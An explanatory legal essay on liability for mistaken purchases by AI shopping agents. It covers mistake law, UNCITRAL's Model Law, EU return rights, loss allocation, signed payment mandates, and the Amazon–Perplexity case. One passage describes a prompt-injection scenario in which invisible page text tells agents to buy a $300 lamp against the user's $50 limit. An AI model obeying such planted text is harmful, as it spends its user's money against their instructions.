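The right protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. If the program makes the mistake, the general law of mistake usually applies, and it gives less protection. A buyer who alone was mistaken can normally cancel the deal only if they did not bear the risk of the mistake. In addition, either the seller must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the deal must be grossly unfair.

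### Three purchases that go wrong

Suppose Omar sends an agent to buy a desk lamp from an online shop.

| Problem | Omar's instruction | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | "One lamp, up to $500", though he meant $50 | A $300 lamp |
| Misread instruction | "One lamp, up to $50" | A $300 lamp |
| Misleading page | "One brass lamp, up to $50" | A $45 plastic lamp that the shop describes as brass |

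If Omar set the wrong limit, American law almost certainly holds him to the purchase. He made the error while instructing his own agent, so the right to undo does not apply. He could argue that the agent belongs to the company that runs it, but the shop probably showed a confirmation screen, which the agent clicked through. The commissioners recommended such screens assuming that a person would read them. The law of mistake does not help Omar either, because many people buy $300 lamps, so the shop had no reason to suspect an error.

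When the agent misreads a correct instruction, the shop receives the same order, so Omar's position against the shop is no better. His complaint is against the agent's provider. If the agent had ordered 50 lamps at $45 each, Omar might be able to cancel, because a shop that gets such an order from a private customer has some reason to suspect a mistake.

Deciding what a shop had reason to know is harder when its side of the sale is automated too. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020. A fault at Quoine, a currency exchange, had led to automated trades in which a company called B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court ruled that it had no right to. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the court looked at what its programmer knew and believed when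 he wrote it. He had not set out to exploit other people's mistakes. If a shop uses a language model to take orders, no programmer has written down how it should respond to an order for 50 lamps, and it is less clear whose knowledge should count.

Omar's case is strongest when the page is misleading. The shop promised a brass lamp and delivered a plastic one, which breaks the contract even if nobody meant to deceive him. It should not matter that only the agent read the description, because if the law treats the agent's order as Omar's act, it should also consider what the agent relied on.

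Hidden instructions are a harder case. Suppose the lamp really is brass, but the page contains invisible text instructing agents to choose the $300 version. If the shop wrote that text, it caused the mistake and should not profit from it. If a stranger planted it in a customer review, Omar and the shop may both be innocent, and Omar is probably in the same position as if his agent had misread him.

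### Rules elsewhere

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) described it as a framework for international contracts that covers artificial intelligence and machine-to-machine deals. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unlike the American Act, it expressly includes systems that operate "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner", so it clearly covers language models.

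Under the Model Law, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, they are attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under a separate article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An order for 50 lamps might meet both conditions, but an order for a $300 lamp would fail the second because the seller would have no reason to know that the user did not expect it.

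The first condition could cause trouble for users of language-model agents. Google already warns people that auto browse may make unexpected purchases. A shop could argue that anyone who has read such a warning should expect an occasional odd order. If that argument succeeded, a provider would weaken its customers' protection by being honest about its agent.

Other legislatures have protected the person who deals with someone else's agent. Under Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), as published by ICT Policy Africa, the user of an electronic agent is bound by a contract whether or not they reviewed it, but a person dealing with the agent is not bound by the terms if they could not review them beforehand.

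European consumer law helps Omar more than any of these statutes because it often makes the cause of the mistake irrelevant. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers return most goods they buy online from a business within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason. The UK has the same rule. Omar could send back all three lamps, though he might have to pay the postage. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

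The 14-day right does not cover a flight, a hotel room for particular dates, or a CD once the customer has broken the seal. It also applies only to purchases from businesses, so it would not have covered students who bought books from each other through Kasbah.

European rules also rely on the customer looking at a screen. Online shops must give consumers a way to find and correct input errors before ordering, and in the UK a customer can generally cancel if the shop doesn't provide one. The order button must make clear that pressing it creates a duty to pay. The 2011 directive on these buttons has no specific rule on whether an agent's click counts as the consumer's own acknowledgement of that duty.

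### Who should bear the loss

Contract law mostly decides whether the user or the shop bears a loss from an agent's purchase. Legislators or courts could still move the loss to someone else. A common test in law and economics is who could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

Suppose an agent makes one bad purchase in every 200 orders and each bad purchase loses $60 on average. That is an average loss of 30 cents per order. Checking an order takes the user two minutes, worth 50 cents at $15 an hour. The provider could run an extra test that costs 4 cents per order and catches half the mistakes.

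| Who acts | Cost of checking | Remaining losses | Total per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| User, who catches every mistake | 50 cents | 0 | 50 cents |
| Provider, which catches half | 4 cents | 15 cents | 19 cents |

If users bear the loss, they would sensibly skip the check, and the provider would save nothing by running the test. The provider might run it anyway to compete for customers, but few people make enough purchases to tell a careful agent from a careless one. If the provider bears the loss, it has a direct reason to spend the 4 cents. This is a good argument for making providers pay when their agents misread clear instructions.

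This argument is weaker when the user sets the wrong limit. The provider cannot know that Omar meant $50, and if it had to refund him anyway, he would have less reason to check what he typed. Some people who regretted a purchase would also claim they had mistyped the limit. A provider that faced such claims might make its agent ask about everything, which would bring back approval fatigue.

The argument for making the seller pay is that sellers can often undo a purchase cheaply. If Omar returns an unopened lamp, the shop can sell it again and loses only the postage and handling. Sellers would also have a reason to query strange orders. But honest shops would be paying for other companies' faulty agents, and would probably raise their prices or refuse to deal with agents. Making the seller pay is much fairer when its own page misled the agent.

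Payment companies can spread losses over millions of purchases, reverse payments and spot patterns that no single shop would see. American federal law already limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Omar would struggle to use that rule, because he gave the agent his card and sent it shopping. If payment companies had to cover agents' mistakes as well as theft, they would probably charge shops more for agents' purchases. They could also refund the customer first, then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so Omar would not have to sue a software company to get back the price of a lamp.

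In practice the user often bears the loss, because pursuing a provider over a small purchase is rarely worth the trouble. British law gives consumers some help, since a business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill and cannot contract out of that duty. Omar would still have to show that the provider had been careless, which may be hard because even a carefully tested model sometimes misreads an instruction. The EU's new product liability directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for money spent on an unwanted lamp.

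### What a payment record can prove

Applying any of these rules requires evidence of what the user asked for. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which records this in digitally signed statements called "mandates". If Omar is present, he approves and signs the final basket, including the price. If he wants the agent to buy while he is away, he signs an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Visa and Mastercard have introduced systems that give an agent a substitute card number whose use the card company can restrict.

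A digital signature shows that someone with the right key approved a particular text and that nobody has changed it since. How much this helps depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | Omar approved $500 | Whether he meant $50 |
| Misread instruction | Omar approved $50 and the agent spent $300 | Who should refund him |
| Misleading page | Omar approved a brass lamp for up to $50 | Whether the lamp is brass |

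The record is most useful when the agent breaks a precise limit. A payment system that checks the limit before paying could prevent the purchase. If Omar had asked for "a nice lamp that isn't too expensive", the signature would prove that he had written those words but not that $300 was too much. A signature also can't show that he read what he approved, or that he was the one holding his phone.

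The law already allows for some of these gaps. The commissioners treated a security procedure as one piece of evidence about who was behind an order, and a court gives it more weight if the procedure is stronger. European payment law goes further. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the payment company's record that someone used the card or account is not necessarily enough to prove that they did.

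### Whether a shop has to deal with an agent

All of this assumes that the shop accepts the agent's order. Shops began refusing shopping agents almost as soon as they appeared. In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, which took the name of an album and compared its price at several online CD shops. Some of the shops blocked it. They had spent money on reviews, samples and advice, which a list of prices left out. A customer could read the reviews in one shop and let the agent find a cheaper copy in another.

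BargainFinder sent its queries from Andersen's own computers, which made them fairly easy to recognise. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with an AI assistant, works through the customer's browser and can place orders from the customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

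A district court temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as customers' permission to use their accounts.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The judges, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), said the assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. They concluded that the customer, using a tool, was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws. The commissioners had used much the same idea in 1999. Treating the agent as a tool makes Omar responsible for the $300 lamp, but it also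 supports his freedom to send an agent shopping.

It was the first decision by a federal appeals court on how the hacking law applies to such agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). But the judges limited it to the facts before them and set no general rule about agents' liability under other laws, Retail Insight Network reported. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

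Amazon then relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit had decided that the customer is the one who visits the store, so the customer may also be the one who breaks its conditions by sending an agent.

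Amazon reasonably wants to know when an agent is shopping. It told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, although Meta said that Muse could not see passwords. Amazon also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app runs its own business between the restaurant and the diner, while an agent may only fill in a form that the customer could have filled in.

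Amazon has commercial reasons too. It complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so people see products unrelated to their shopping history. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's explanation, that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. The CD shops had a similar worry, since an agent that compares products for customers makes a shop's efforts to influence their choice less valuable.

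The case is still going on. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Even if Perplexity wins, Amazon might not have to serve Perplexity's assistant. The August ruling limited Amazon's use of the hacking laws but did not order it to stop blocking the agents it can recognise.
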